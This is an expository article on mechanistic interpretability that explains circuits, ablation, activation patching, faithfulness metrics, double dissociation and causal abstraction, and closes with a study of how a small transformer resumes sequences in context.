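# Telling Apart Several Mechanisms Behind One Behaviour in Neural Networks

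## Behaviour, mechanism and circuit: the basic ideas

Training a neural network adjusts its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine what it computes, until its outputs are right, but largely leaves open how the network produces them. Two networks can therefore compute the same answers in different ways, and one network can have several ways of computing the same answer. Telling these apart is a problem in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what trained models compute internally.

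Suppose a model has to label strings of brackets as valid or invalid. Under one rule, a string is valid if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones. A stricter rule also requires the brackets to nest, which means that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones at any point when reading from the left. Both rules accept "(())" and reject "(()", but only the first accepts "())(", which has two brackets of each kind but whose third symbol closes a bracket that was never opened. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained models on a million strings that each satisfy both rules or neither. A model can score perfectly on such data with either rule, so testing it on more data of the same sort will not show which rule it follows.

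A model that has learned an unintended rule tends to fail under conditions in which nobody has tested it. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan.

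Labelling bracket strings is a *behaviour*, a regular relation between a model's inputs and outputs. A *mechanism* is the internal computation that produces a behaviour, described by what information it uses and how. The description has to be at a useful level of abstraction. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, draw a comparison with cognitive science, where one can study the brain's biochemistry or observable behaviour, but much of the interest is in the algorithm between these two levels. Researchers can inspect every weight in a neural network, but they lack a description at the intermediate level, such as "it counts" or "it tracks nesting".

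### Inside a transformer

Most of the work on this problem concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. The outline below follows Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*. Text enters the model as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds two things to the vector at each position:

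new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

The attention output comes from several *attention heads*, the parts that move information between positions. Each head assigns weights to the current token and the ones before it, then brings in a weighted mixture of information from them. A *feed-forward block* works on one position at a time. The running sum at each position is the *residual stream*. Every head and block takes its input from this sum and adds its output back, so a head in a late layer can use the output of a head in an early layer. At the last position, the model converts the final vector into a score, or *logit*, for each token in its vocabulary, then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

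A *component* is any part of this structure that a researcher can intervene on, such as a head or a feed-forward block. An *edge* is a connection through which one component receives another's output.

### A circuit for finding the indirect object

The natural next word in the unfinished sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" is "Mary". Researchers call the task of completing such sentences indirect object identification, or IOI. It has been the field's standard test case since Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how GPT-2 Small performs it in *Interpretability in the Wild*. This early OpenAI language model has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates, filling in random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these sentences, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong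 one 99.3% of the time. The right name's logit was 3.56 higher on average, and a gap of that size means odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name.

The proposed algorithm finds the names in the sentence, discards any name that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains. Three groups of attention heads perform most of this computation.

- *Duplicate token heads* act at the second "John". They attend back to the first "John" and write its position into the residual stream.
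- *S-inhibition heads* (S stands for the subject, John) carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it turns the next group's attention away from both occurrences of "John".
- *Name mover heads* attend to the names and copy whichever one they attend to. With "John" suppressed, that is "Mary".

The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. Two of the other classes, previous token heads and induction heads, work together to detect the repeated name by a different method. An induction head attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token. Negative name mover heads make the right answer less likely, and Wang and colleagues only speculate about why. The last class, backup name mover heads, takes over the copying if the regular name mover heads are disabled.

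A *circuit* is a subset of a model's components and connections that reproduces a behaviour when the rest is switched off. It identifies the parts involved, while a mechanism also explains what they compute. Wang and colleagues supplied both, but for a narrow behaviour. As Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) point out in *Summing Up the Facts*, their account explains why the model outputs "Mary" rather than "John", but not why it outputs a name at all. The circuit is also limited to attention heads. Wang and colleagues kept the feed-forward blocks running throughout, and the model cannot do the task if all the ones after the first layer are removed.

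### Ablation and activation patching

The oldest way to show that a component such as a head matters is *ablation*, which means running the model on an input, replacing the component's output with something uninformative, letting the later layers recompute, and checking whether the answer changes. If "Mary" is no longer the highest-scoring answer, the component was contributing to it.

The replacement can be zero, but zero is arbitrary, and later components may depend on the head's usual output being roughly constant. Wang and colleagues therefore used an average over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names. This average keeps what the sentences share, such as the fact that a name comes next, and removes what varies, which is the particular name. A third option is to insert the component's value from a run on one other input. The choice of replacement partly determines which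 question the experiment answers. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) write in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that, for the IOI circuit, zero ablation suits a researcher who wants the circuit to include whatever makes the model output a name, while mean ablation suits one who takes it for granted that the model will output a name.

*Activation patching*, also called an interchange intervention, is a more precise version of this last option. An activation is an internal value that the model computes on a particular input. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) illustrate the procedure by asking which components lead the model to complete "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Researchers first run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations. They then run it on "The Colosseum is in", but replace one component's activation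 with the saved one. If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that component carried information about the landmark. Repeating this for every component shows where the model carries that information.

The map shows only what differs between the two prompts. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would locate the components that represent the language, and patching between "in the city of" and "in the country of" would locate those that determine which fact the model retrieves.

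The direction of copying also matters. The procedure just described replaces an activation in the run whose answer one wants to explain with an activation from another run. If this breaks the answer, the original activation was *necessary* in that setting. One can also copy an activation from the Colosseum run into the Louvre run. If the model then answers "Rome", the activation was *sufficient* to restore that answer. The two tests can disagree. An unchanged output also does not rule out a component's involvement. If two components must both carry the new landmark before the answer changes, copying either one alone changes nothing, although both are involved. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts such methods for non-experts, treats an unchanged output as a sign that the relevant information was encoded elsewhere, but this inference does not always hold.

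### Faithfulness

Once researchers have a candidate circuit, they test it by ablating everything *outside* it. *Faithfulness* measures how closely the circuit alone then reproduces the full model's behaviour. A common formula, which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) adopt in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, is

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

Here m is a score for the behaviour, usually the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one. G is the full model, C is the model with only the circuit intact, and ∅ is the "empty circuit", the model with every component ablated.

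In an invented example, the full model favours "Mary" over "John" by 4 logits, so m(G) = 4. Setting every component to its value on a sentence where "John" is correct makes the model favour "John" by 1 logit, so m(∅) = −1. The circuit alone reaches m(C) = 3. Its faithfulness is (3 + 1) / (4 + 1) = 0.8, so it recovers 80% of the distance between the empty circuit and the full model. Faithfulness can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. If the ablation also removes components that work against the right answer, the circuit may reach m(C) = 5 and score 1.2. A circuit that does worse than the empty one scores below zero.

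There are other measures. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the circuit's probabilities for all possible next tokens with the full model's and equals zero when they match. Wang and colleagues left out the empty circuit and simply divided their circuit's average logit difference by the full model's, which gave 87%.

That 87% depends heavily on how the ablation is done. Miller and colleagues retested the same circuit with different methods: ablating individual edges instead of whole heads, taking replacement values from another sentence instead of an average, and ablating at all token positions instead of selected ones. Some combinations put the score above 100% and others below 0%, so a faithfulness score means little without the ablation method. Even with the method held fixed, scores varied widely from prompt to prompt, so a good average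 can hide many prompts on which the circuit behaves quite unlike the model.

A high score also doesn't show that the circuit includes everything the model uses to produce the behaviour. Wang and colleagues give a toy example in which a model runs two identical circuits in parallel and answers correctly if either one succeeds. Each circuit alone is perfectly faithful, so a researcher could find one and miss the other. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds the reverse test, which ablates the circuit itself and measures how much of the behaviour is lost.

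### Three meanings of "several mechanisms"

The claim that a model has several mechanisms for one behaviour can mean different things, and an experiment suited to testing one meaning can miss the others.

Having several mechanisms behind one behaviour can mean that the model handles different inputs, or different tokens of one output, in different ways. In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025) report a small transformer that uses one mechanism to predict the first item of a resumed sequence and another to predict the items after it. Finding such a division requires analysing the cases separately. Circuit searches usually average importance scores over a whole dataset and return a single circuit. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) show that this circuit can be faithful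 even when it combines parts of distinct mechanisms.

It can also mean that several mechanisms contribute to the same output at once. Chughtai and colleagues found that when a model completes "The Colosseum is in the country of", some heads raise the logits of things connected with the Colosseum, such as Italy and Rome, while others raise the logits of countries in general, such as Italy and Spain. "Italy" ends up with the highest logit because both groups raise it. Neither contribution has to be enough by itself, and removing one may weaken the answer without eliminating it.

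It can also mean that one mechanism stays inactive until another fails. Vaidyanathan and colleagues borrow an example from the philosophy of causation, in which Suzy's rock shatters a bottle just before Billy's would have. Suzy's throw caused the break even though the bottle would have broken without it. The backup name movers are like Billy's rock. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the regular name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. A researcher would hardly notice the backups in the unaltered model, and might wrongly conclude from the ablation that the regular name movers had never mattered.

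### Inputs that separate the candidates

Ablation and patching alter the model, but one can also leave it unchanged and vary the input. A *discriminating input* is one on which two candidate mechanisms would produce different outputs. For example, "())(" discriminates between the two bracket rules.

Such inputs are often *out of distribution* (OOD), meaning that the training data contained no inputs of that kind, or almost none. Training penalises wrong answers, so the network would probably not have kept a rule that often failed on the training data. The remaining candidate rules agree on nearly all of that data and disagree mostly outside it. The usual test set does not help to separate them, because researchers make it by splitting one pool of data at random, so it has the same regularities as the training set. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with a network that learned to tell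 pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The stars were also larger. A rule based on shape, size or location would have worked, and no test picture from the same source could show which one the network used. When the researchers moved the shapes around, the network did no better than random guessing, because it had learned to rely on location.

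A discriminating input can be ordinary text, though. The proposed IOI algorithm discards the repeated name, so it should have no basis for choosing between the names when both occur twice. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John hands anything over. GPT-2's training data presumably held plenty of similar text, but the 15 templates did not. The model now gave the wrong name the higher probability 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra sentence about John instead left the error rate at 0.4%, so the added length does not explain the increase. The result supports the idea that the model relies on detecting repetition. It also shows that the account is incomplete, since GPT-2 Small still favoured Mary in about three cases out of four, which discarding repeated names cannot explain.

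## What follows, in theory, from matching outputs and selective damage

Let f and g be two functions, and let T be the set of inputs tested. If f(x) = g(x) for every x in T, then any accuracy score, error pattern or correlation computed from the outputs on T is the same for both. A larger test set helps only if it contains an input on which f and g differ, such as "())(" for the two bracket rules. Otherwise, one has to intervene inside the network to tell them apart.

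Two mechanisms can give the same output on every possible input, in which case testing more inputs cannot tell them apart. For example, the function XOR ("exclusive or") outputs 1 if exactly one of its two binary inputs is 1. A network could compute it as (A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B), which checks that at least one input is 1 but not both. It could also compute it as (A AND NOT B) OR (B AND NOT A), which checks for each acceptable case separately. The two methods agree on all four possible inputs but differ in their intermediate values. Only the first method has an intermediate value for "at least one input is 1", and forcing that value to 0 should make the output 0 whatever the inputs are.

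### From unusual inputs back to ordinary ones

Suppose a discriminating input does exist and the bracket network accepts "())(". The network may still contain both a counter and a nesting check. The two agreed on every training string, so training never determined which one decides the output when they disagree. The answer on "())(" shows only that the counter decides it there. On ordinary strings, the network might still rely on the nesting check or on both, and the counter might even be inactive unless something about a string is unfamiliar.

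The comments under *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, an online post, describe a general way to build such cases. The method takes any model and any finite set of inputs, then adds a branch that does nothing on that set but changes the output on one further input. Output tests within the set cannot detect the branch, and the output on the further input reveals little about how the model handles the rest.

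Concluding that the mechanism also contributes to ordinary behaviour therefore requires a separate argument. Training can provide part of it. Training shapes weights mainly through their effect on the training outputs, so a mechanism that works well on unusual inputs probably affected those outputs at some point, though perhaps only early on or only for some inputs. More direct evidence comes from ablating the mechanism on ordinary inputs and checking whether the outputs change, though a backup mechanism can hide the effect.

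Removing part of a network, like giving it a strange input, can put it into states that never occurred in training. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) set weights to zero in five language models of about a billion parameters each, then scored the resulting text for symptoms of aphasia, the loss of language after brain injury. For this reason, they treat the symptoms as the result of a stress test, not a readout of what the damaged part normally does.

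### Single and double dissociation

Neuropsychologists infer the organisation of the healthy mind from people with brain injuries, and they have argued for decades about what selective damage reveals. A *single dissociation* occurs when damage impairs one task and spares another. This may happen only because the impaired task is harder. *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) cites an example from the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice, a patient who can still read common words but not rare ones. Rare words are harder to read, and nobody would infer that the brain has a separate system for them.

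Ablating one head in a language model can also make it fail one task but not another, even if the head contributes equally to both. Suppose the right answer's logit is 5 above the next highest when the model names capital cities, and 0.5 above when it completes rhymes. If ablating the head reduces both margins by 1 logit, the model still gets the capitals right but now gets the rhymes wrong.

In 1955 the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber proposed looking for the reverse case as well. In a *double dissociation*, one injury impairs task 1 more than task 2, and another injury does the opposite. Davies describes how such a pair changed the theory of memory. After surgery on both temporal lobes, the patient HM could repeat six digits but could not form lasting memories of new events. This fit the view, dominant in the 1960s, that everything enters long-term memory through short-term memory. But another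 patient, KF, could recall only the first of two digits after a head injury, yet learned new material normally. This suggested that information can enter long-term memory without passing through the short-term store.

The scores below come from two patients with reading disorders (Bullinaria, 2005, *Connectionist Neuropsychology*). Concrete words are words such as "table", and abstract words are ones such as "justice".

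| Patient | Concrete words read correctly | Abstract words read correctly |
|---|---|---|
| PW | 67% | 13% |
| CAV | 36% | 55% |

PW scores 54 points higher on concrete words than on abstract ones, while CAV scores 19 points higher on abstract words. If abstract words were simply harder, CAV should have done worse on them too.

Shallice asks for a cross-over between patients, in which each beats the other on one of the tasks. PW and CAV meet this requirement. Different amounts of damage to one shared resource cannot produce a cross-over, because whoever has more of the resource left should do at least as well on both tasks. They can, however, produce a reversal along the rows, in which each patient does better on a different task. Suppose two tasks depend on a single system, and performance on task 1 barely falls with mild damage but collapses with severe damage, while performance on task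 2 declines steadily. A mildly damaged patient might score 95% on task 1 and 70% on task 2, and a severely damaged one 10% and 20%. This is a reversal but not a cross-over, because the severely damaged patient does worse on both tasks.

### Crossed deficits in a single network

Plaut and Shallice (1993), in *Deep Dyslexia*, produced a cross-over by damaging a single small neural network. The network had learned to read 40 words, half of them concrete and half abstract, by converting letters into features of meaning and then converting those features into sounds. A direct pathway ran from the letters through a layer of intermediate units to the meaning units. A group of "clean-up" units then moved the resulting approximate meaning towards the exact meaning of a known word. They removed randomly chosen connections from one set at a time, repeated this 50 times for each set and severity of damage,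 and averaged the scores.

| Connections removed | Concrete words | Abstract words |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 20% of those from letters to intermediate units | 52.7% | 25.4% |
| 70% of those from meaning units to clean-up units | 28.4% | 42.7% |

In Plaut and Shallice's explanation, concrete words engage the clean-up units more strongly because they have more meaning features in this network. The clean-up units can therefore often repair a concrete word when the direct pathway is faulty. Abstract words get little help from these units and depend on the direct pathway, so many of them survive severe damage to the clean-up units. Moderate damage there made no reliable difference between the word types. Results from the undamaged network partly support this explanation. Concrete words drove the clean-up units to values near 0 or 1, while abstract words tended to leave them near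 0.5. But Plaut and Shallice had also expected abstract words to be better organised by meaning before the clean-up took effect, and they found the opposite.

Both parts of the network help to process both concrete and abstract words, although the scores alone might suggest a separate mechanism for each. Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, describes the network as having no separable components. Bullinaria thinks the disagreement is about the word "module", since nobody disputes that the two damaged sites contribute in different proportions to the two kinds of word. That seems right, and a double dissociation supports no stronger conclusion, because two tasks can show a perfect one and still share almost all their processing. Chater (2003), in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, imagines one person who is allergic to prawns but can eat peanuts, and another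 with the reverse allergy. It would be a mistake to infer that people digest prawns and peanuts with separate systems.

Crossed deficits can also arise by chance. Juola and Plunkett, in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* (2000), obtained apparent double dissociations from a network with a single mechanism, and argue that these are just the tails of a bell curve. Random lesions of the same size harm each task by varying amounts, so researchers who try many and report the two most striking will probably find a double dissociation. Averaging over 50 lesions, as Plaut and Shallice did, guards against this. Bullinaria finds that these chance dissociations are most common in small networks, where losing one unit can change an answer. Avoiding them can take tens or hundreds of times as many hidden units as the task strictly needs.

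### Reversed association

Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, had already argued that a single process can mimic a double dissociation. The cross-over test assumes that more of the shared resource helps both tasks, or at least harms neither. If the resource helps one task and hurts the other, one process is enough to produce the dissociation. A network's bias towards guessing concrete words would have these opposite effects, since increasing it raises the score on concrete words and lowers the score on abstract ones.

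They proposed a stricter criterion, *reversed association*, in which the two scores move in the same direction across some pair of conditions and in opposite directions across another. Suppose both scores depend on one quantity p, so that t₁ = g₁(p) and t₂ = g₂(p), and each function is monotonic, meaning that it only ever rises or only ever falls. Then the plot of t₁ against t₂ also only rises or only falls. In a reversed association it does both, so either the scores don't depend on a single quantity or at least one of the functions isn't monotonic.

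Plaut and Shallice's network also passes this stricter test. Either kind of damage lowers both scores, but switching from one kind to the other lowers one score and raises the other. The test therefore correctly rules out a single underlying quantity, but it does not show that each task has its own mechanism.

*Beyond Existence* (Kadlec and van Rooij, 2003) compares seven models, which differ in whether there are one or two processes, whether the tasks share them, and whether one process depends on the other. If we assume only that both task functions are monotonic, a reversed association excludes only the single-process model. It does not show that the two processes vary independently, although Dunn and Kirsner had claimed it does. In the paper's counter-example, a score is p₁ + p₂, and p₂ always equals −p₁². The score is then p₁ − p₁², which rises until p₁ reaches 0.5 and then falls, even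 though p₁ alone determines both p₂ and the score.

Monotonicity is doubtful in a transformer. GPT-2 Small's negative name mover heads lower the model's score for the right answer, so leaving more of the model intact does not always improve performance.

Davies responds that double dissociation, like other scientific evidence, shifts the balance between competing explanations without proving any of them. Researchers still have to ask which explanation best accounts for everything known. On that view the test remains useful, and researchers still apply it to networks. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) trained recurrent networks on 11 tasks, including responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus and reporting which of two stimuli was stronger. They scored dissociation with an index that rises with selective impairment and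 falls with collateral damage. In networks with the smooth activation function tanh, ablating sets of individual neurons gave an index of 0.00. Ablating combinations of neurons found by rotating the network's internal space gave 0.37, and using a more flexible linear transformation gave 0.47. A failure to find a double dissociation may therefore only mean that the researcher divided the network into the wrong components.

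### Counting the explanations

If there are many ways to divide a network, several may pass the same test. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examines how many do in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Its main example is a network that computes XOR with two hidden layers of three units each.

They first searched for circuits by taking every possible subset of the network, deleting everything else, and checking whether what remained still computed XOR perfectly. They found 85. They then tried to interpret each circuit by assigning a logic gate to every unit, and kept the assignments that were consistent with the units' activations. Often more than one assignment is consistent. For example, a hypothetical unit might output 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.4 or 0.6 when one of them is 1, and 0.9 when both are. With a threshold at 0.2 the unit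 computes OR, and with a threshold at 0.8 it computes AND. The circuits had 45,543 valid interpretations in all, an average of 535.8 each.

Méloux and colleagues also started from an algorithm and searched the network for it. They measured the fit by *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. They tested only two algorithms, the XOR recipes described above. Both reached 100%, and together they fitted the network in 159 different ways.

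As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median count rose from 38 to 910,000 for interpreted circuits and from 8 to 3,700 for located algorithms. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network on more logic gates at once reduced the count, up to about four gates, perhaps because this left less spare capacity. In a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

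These totals overstate the disagreement somewhat, because two circuits that differ by even one connection count as separate circuits. The result for the XOR recipes is harder to dismiss, because they are different algorithms and both get a perfect score on the standard causal test. Whether circuits in large language models are as unstable is a separate empirical question.

Having several interpretations of the same network is sometimes harmless. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that interpretations depend on the chosen level of abstraction, and that any circuit is trivially an interpretation of itself. Similarly, a line-by-line description of a program and a one-sentence summary can both be right. Méloux and colleagues tried to exclude such cases by holding fixed both what they wanted to explain and how they simplified it.

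They then ask whether anyone needs a unique explanation. If the purpose is to predict or control a model, any explanation that lets us do so well is enough. Similarly, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. But if the purpose is to understand what the network actually does, current criteria are too weak. In their experiments, preferring the simplest candidate did not narrow the candidates to one. They suggest setting stricter causal requirements, including a causal justification for whatever an explanation leaves out, and testing each explanation against several criteria at once.

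The pragmatic answer works only while the rival explanations make the same predictions. The two bracket rules predict equally well on the training data but disagree about "())(", so anyone who chose between them for convenience would be wrong about that string half the time.

### Dependence on the chosen inputs

Causal abstraction, the framework behind interchange intervention accuracy, defines precisely what it means for a network to carry out an algorithm. There must be a mapping from the network's internal states to the algorithm's variables, such that intervening on a variable has the same effect as intervening on the matching part of the network. Whether this holds can depend on the choice of allowed inputs.

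*Small foundational puzzle* isolates the problem using a model with two inputs, only one of which affects the output. If the two inputs are equal in every case considered, a simplified model that attributes the output to the irrelevant input can satisfy the formal definition of a causal abstraction. The simplified model then predicts the wrong output when the inputs differ.

One commenter argues that every causal model needs assumptions about its inputs, and that no finite set of inputs can guarantee what happens on others. The post's author agrees, but objects mainly that the simplified model gets the cause wrong even on the restricted inputs, where all its predictions are correct. Another commenter would keep such explanations, since they may describe typical behaviour well, but attach an explicit condition such as "x₁ = x₂". The author accepts that this makes the predictions reliable,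 but not that it makes the explanation a good account of the mechanism. The condition still seems useful because it shows where the explanation has support and which input to try next.

The choice of mapping matters as much as the choice of inputs. Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that if the mapping can be arbitrarily complex, any algorithm counts as an abstraction of any network that solves the same task. The proof assumes, among other things, that no layer loses information about the input and that researchers intervene only with internal values that some input can produce, as they usually do.

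Their experiments went further than the theorem. They used flexible non-linear mappings to match language models with random weights, which cannot do anything useful, to an algorithm for the IOI task whose single internal variable records the order of the names. Interchange intervention accuracy on held-out sentences reached 100%. With linear mappings, accuracy came close to that level only after the model was trained. A perfect score can therefore reflect the power of the mapping rather than how the model works. Restricting the mapping to linear functions, as Saha and colleagues do, removes the worst of this freedom, but it also assumes something about how networks store information.

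In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) defend the framework but accept that it needs limits on the mapping, and suggest that generalisation and prediction are the best guide to choosing them. They consider a network that follows a simple algorithm except on one pair of inputs, where it makes a mistake. A more complicated algorithm that includes the mistake fits the network perfectly, so by the strict definition the network carries out the complicated one. Yet the simple algorithm may be the better explanation, because it lets us call the exception an error and may predict more elsewhere, though only tests on further inputs can show whether it does.

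## Out-of-distribution tests and pruning in a small transformer trained on recall

Daniels and colleagues designed a task on which two mechanisms give the same answers for almost all the training data, then built inputs for which their answers differ. They also searched the trained network for circuits and tracked its errors through training.

### The task

The data are sequences of *states*, each a list of five numbers. Within a sequence, every state determines the next one:

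x(i+1) = U x(i)

Here U is a 5 × 5 orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects a vector without changing its length. Each *system* has its own random U. The starting states have an average squared length of 1, so a model that always predicted zeros would have an average squared error of 1. There is no noise, so the five before-and-after pairs in six consecutive states are enough to solve for all 25 entries of U and predict the rest of the sequence exactly.

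A training example is a window of 251 positions that switches between systems. Each system has its own opening and closing labels, which mark the start and end of its segments like a pair of brackets. If a system returns later in the window, it keeps the same labels and its sequence continues from where it stopped. Training reassigns the labels at random for every example, so the model cannot memorise which label goes with which matrix and has to work out both from the prompt. This is a form of *in-context learning*, which means performing a task from information in the prompt, without changing the model's weights.

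The model is a GPT-2-style transformer with 12 layers, 8 attention heads per layer and 2.42 million parameters, about a fiftieth the size of GPT-2 Small. It predicts the next state as five numbers, and training minimises the squared error of these predictions, excluding those at label positions.

A test prompt begins with ten states from each of N systems, which is more than enough to determine every matrix. One of the opening labels then appears a second time, followed by the next ten states of its system. The model makes its *first prediction* right after the repeated label, before any resumed state, and its *later predictions* after at least one resumed state. The errors below are medians over many starting states, except where noted.

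### Two ways to resume a sequence

A made-up example in two dimensions shows the difference between the candidate mechanisms. System A turns each point a quarter turn anticlockwise, and system B turns each point a quarter turn clockwise. The prompt has shown three states of each:

- A: (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0)
- B: (0, 2), (2, 0), (0, −2)

Now A's opening label appears again. The right continuation is (0, −1), then (1, 0).

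*Recall by label* finds the earlier segment with the same label, works out its rule and applies it, which gives both answers. *Recall from the observed state* ignores labels. Just after the opening label, it cannot choose between A's next state, (0, −1), and B's, (−2, 0). Once (0, −1) has appeared, only A's sequence fits, so the mechanism applies an anticlockwise turn and predicts (1, 0).

The first prediction therefore requires the label. Without it, a model can do no better than average the candidates. With N equally likely, unrelated candidates, the average squared error of this guess is (N − 1)/N, or 0.5 for two systems and 0.8 for five. From the second prediction on, the label and the observed state each identify the system, and the two mechanisms agree on ordinary prompts.

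### A wrong label

In their first out-of-distribution test, Daniels and colleagues replaced the final opening label with the label of another system in the prompt, but left the states unchanged. In the example, B's label would now introduce (0, −1). Recall by label would first predict (−2, 0), then turn (0, −1) clockwise and predict (−1, 0), although the right answer is (1, 0). Recall from the observed state would still get the later predictions right.

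The first prediction followed the label. Its error rose sharply late in training, at the stage where the error on ordinary prompts falls sharply. The later predictions were almost unaffected. With two systems, after 20 million training examples, the error on the second prediction was about 0.02 whether the label was right or wrong.

Until the first resumed state arrives, the prompt is an ordinary one for continuing system B. The model continues B, and its prediction counts as an error only because A's states come next. The result for the first prediction therefore does not depend on how the model handles unusual input.

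For the later predictions, however, the label and the state contradict each other. The result shows only which one determines the prediction when the two disagree, as with the bracket network's answer on "())(".

### Synchronised states

A second test made the states uninformative, so that only the label could help. Daniels and colleagues picked one state and ran every system backwards from it, so that all the sequences in the prompt would reach that state next. This works because the transpose of an orthogonal matrix undoes the matrix. In the example, B's segment could be (−1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0), so that both systems continue with (0, −1). After that, A goes to (1, 0) and B goes to (−1, 0).

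If the model recalls by label, its errors should be low throughout. If it recalls from the observed state, it should fail on the second prediction and, if this mechanism works well, recover on the third, because two successive states are enough to identify the system.

The error on the first prediction again fell late in training. This is weak evidence for recall by label, since every system had the same next state and picking any of them would have worked. On the second prediction, with two systems, the error stayed near 1.0 throughout training, versus about 0.01 on ordinary prompts. The model evidently could not use the label to choose between the two matrices. It also did not use the states as well as it could have, since averaging the two candidates would have given an error of about 0.5.

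The third and later predictions were also much worse than on ordinary prompts, although the information needed to identify the system was now available. Daniels and colleagues therefore describe the mechanism as suboptimal recall from the observed state. One possible reason is that the model recognises sequences partly by the length of their vectors. An orthogonal matrix preserves length, so in ordinary prompts a resumed state has the same length as the earlier states of its own system and usually a different length from those of other systems. The vectors in synchronised sequences all have the same length, so this cue would be missing at the second position and every later one.

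### An unseen label

The third test introduced the resumed sequence with a label that had not yet appeared in the prompt. In training, such a label always means that a new system is starting. A model that recalls by label should therefore treat the sequence as new, predict values close to zero at first, and then learn the rule from scratch. A model that recalls from the observed state should identify the old sequence and continue it accurately from the second prediction on.

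The error on the first prediction stayed near 1, which is consistent with both hypotheses. The later predictions were as good as on ordinary prompts until about 30 million training examples, when the errors on the second and third predictions rose abruptly. The model had begun to treat the old sequence at least partly as a new one, shortly after it had learned to use labels for the first prediction.

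This result rules out the simple account in which the label determines the first prediction and the states alone determine the rest. The wrong-label and unseen-label prompts contain the same states and differ only in the final opening label, so if the later predictions ignored labels, their errors would be the same in both tests. In the fully trained model, the errors differ. The later predictions depend on whether the label is familiar, but apparently not on which familiar label it is.

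### A familiar label on a new sequence

The last test did the reverse, attaching the label of a system already in the prompt to states from a system that had not appeared. If the model recalls by label, it should keep applying the labelled system's matrix, but if it relies on the states, it should find no match and start learning the new rule.

On the first prediction the model followed the label, which was again correct given what it had seen so far. Its later predictions matched those for new sequences with a proper new label, so the familiar label did not stop the model from treating the sequence as new. Taken together with the previous tests, the results are uneven.

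| Final opening label | States that follow | Later predictions, late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Old sequence resumes | Continue the old sequence |
| Another system's | Old sequence resumes | Continue the old sequence |
| Unseen | Old sequence resumes | Partly start afresh |
| Familiar | New sequence begins | Start afresh |

Either an unseen label or an unfamiliar state can make the model start afresh. One reading that fits all four rows is that the model uses the observed state to select which earlier sequence to continue, while an unseen label can partly override the search for a match. Daniels and colleagues conclude more cautiously that the mechanism for starting afresh may not rely on labels alone or on states alone. That may be why they write of "at least two" mechanisms, whereas the version titled *Different simultaneous mechanisms for in-context recall have distinct learning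 dynamics* gives the number as two.

### Evidence from ordinary prompts

All four tests contain combinations that training would almost never produce, but other measurements in the study suggest that the division between first and later predictions also exists on normal data. When Daniels and colleagues varied the number of systems in an ordinary prompt from 1 to 19, the error on the first prediction stayed at about 0.015, while the errors on later predictions grew steadily with the number of systems.

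This increase makes sense if the model has to match a state against the earlier sequences, since more systems mean more possible mismatches. It would be odd if the model used the label throughout, because a label identifies its system equally well among two or nineteen. Part of the increase may have another cause, because the model's sixth to eighth predictions are also somewhat worse when a new system starts late in a crowded prompt, and those predictions involve no recall.

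The position of the original segment also affects the two predictions differently. With 19 systems in the prompt, the first prediction is more accurate when that segment came early, while the second is slightly more accurate when it came last.

### The order in which the abilities emerge

The model learned to continue a resumed sequence well before it learned to restart one from its label. It became able to start afresh on a new system after about 2 million training examples. On resumed sequences, predictions after the first then improved over a long period while the first did not. The error on the first prediction began to fall only after about 15 million examples when the prompt contained one system, and closer to 25 million when it contained five. It fell much more abruptly than the error on later predictions. The sensitivity to unseen labels came last, at around 30 million examples. After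 62.5 million the model was overfitting, and Daniels and colleagues took that point as the end of useful training.

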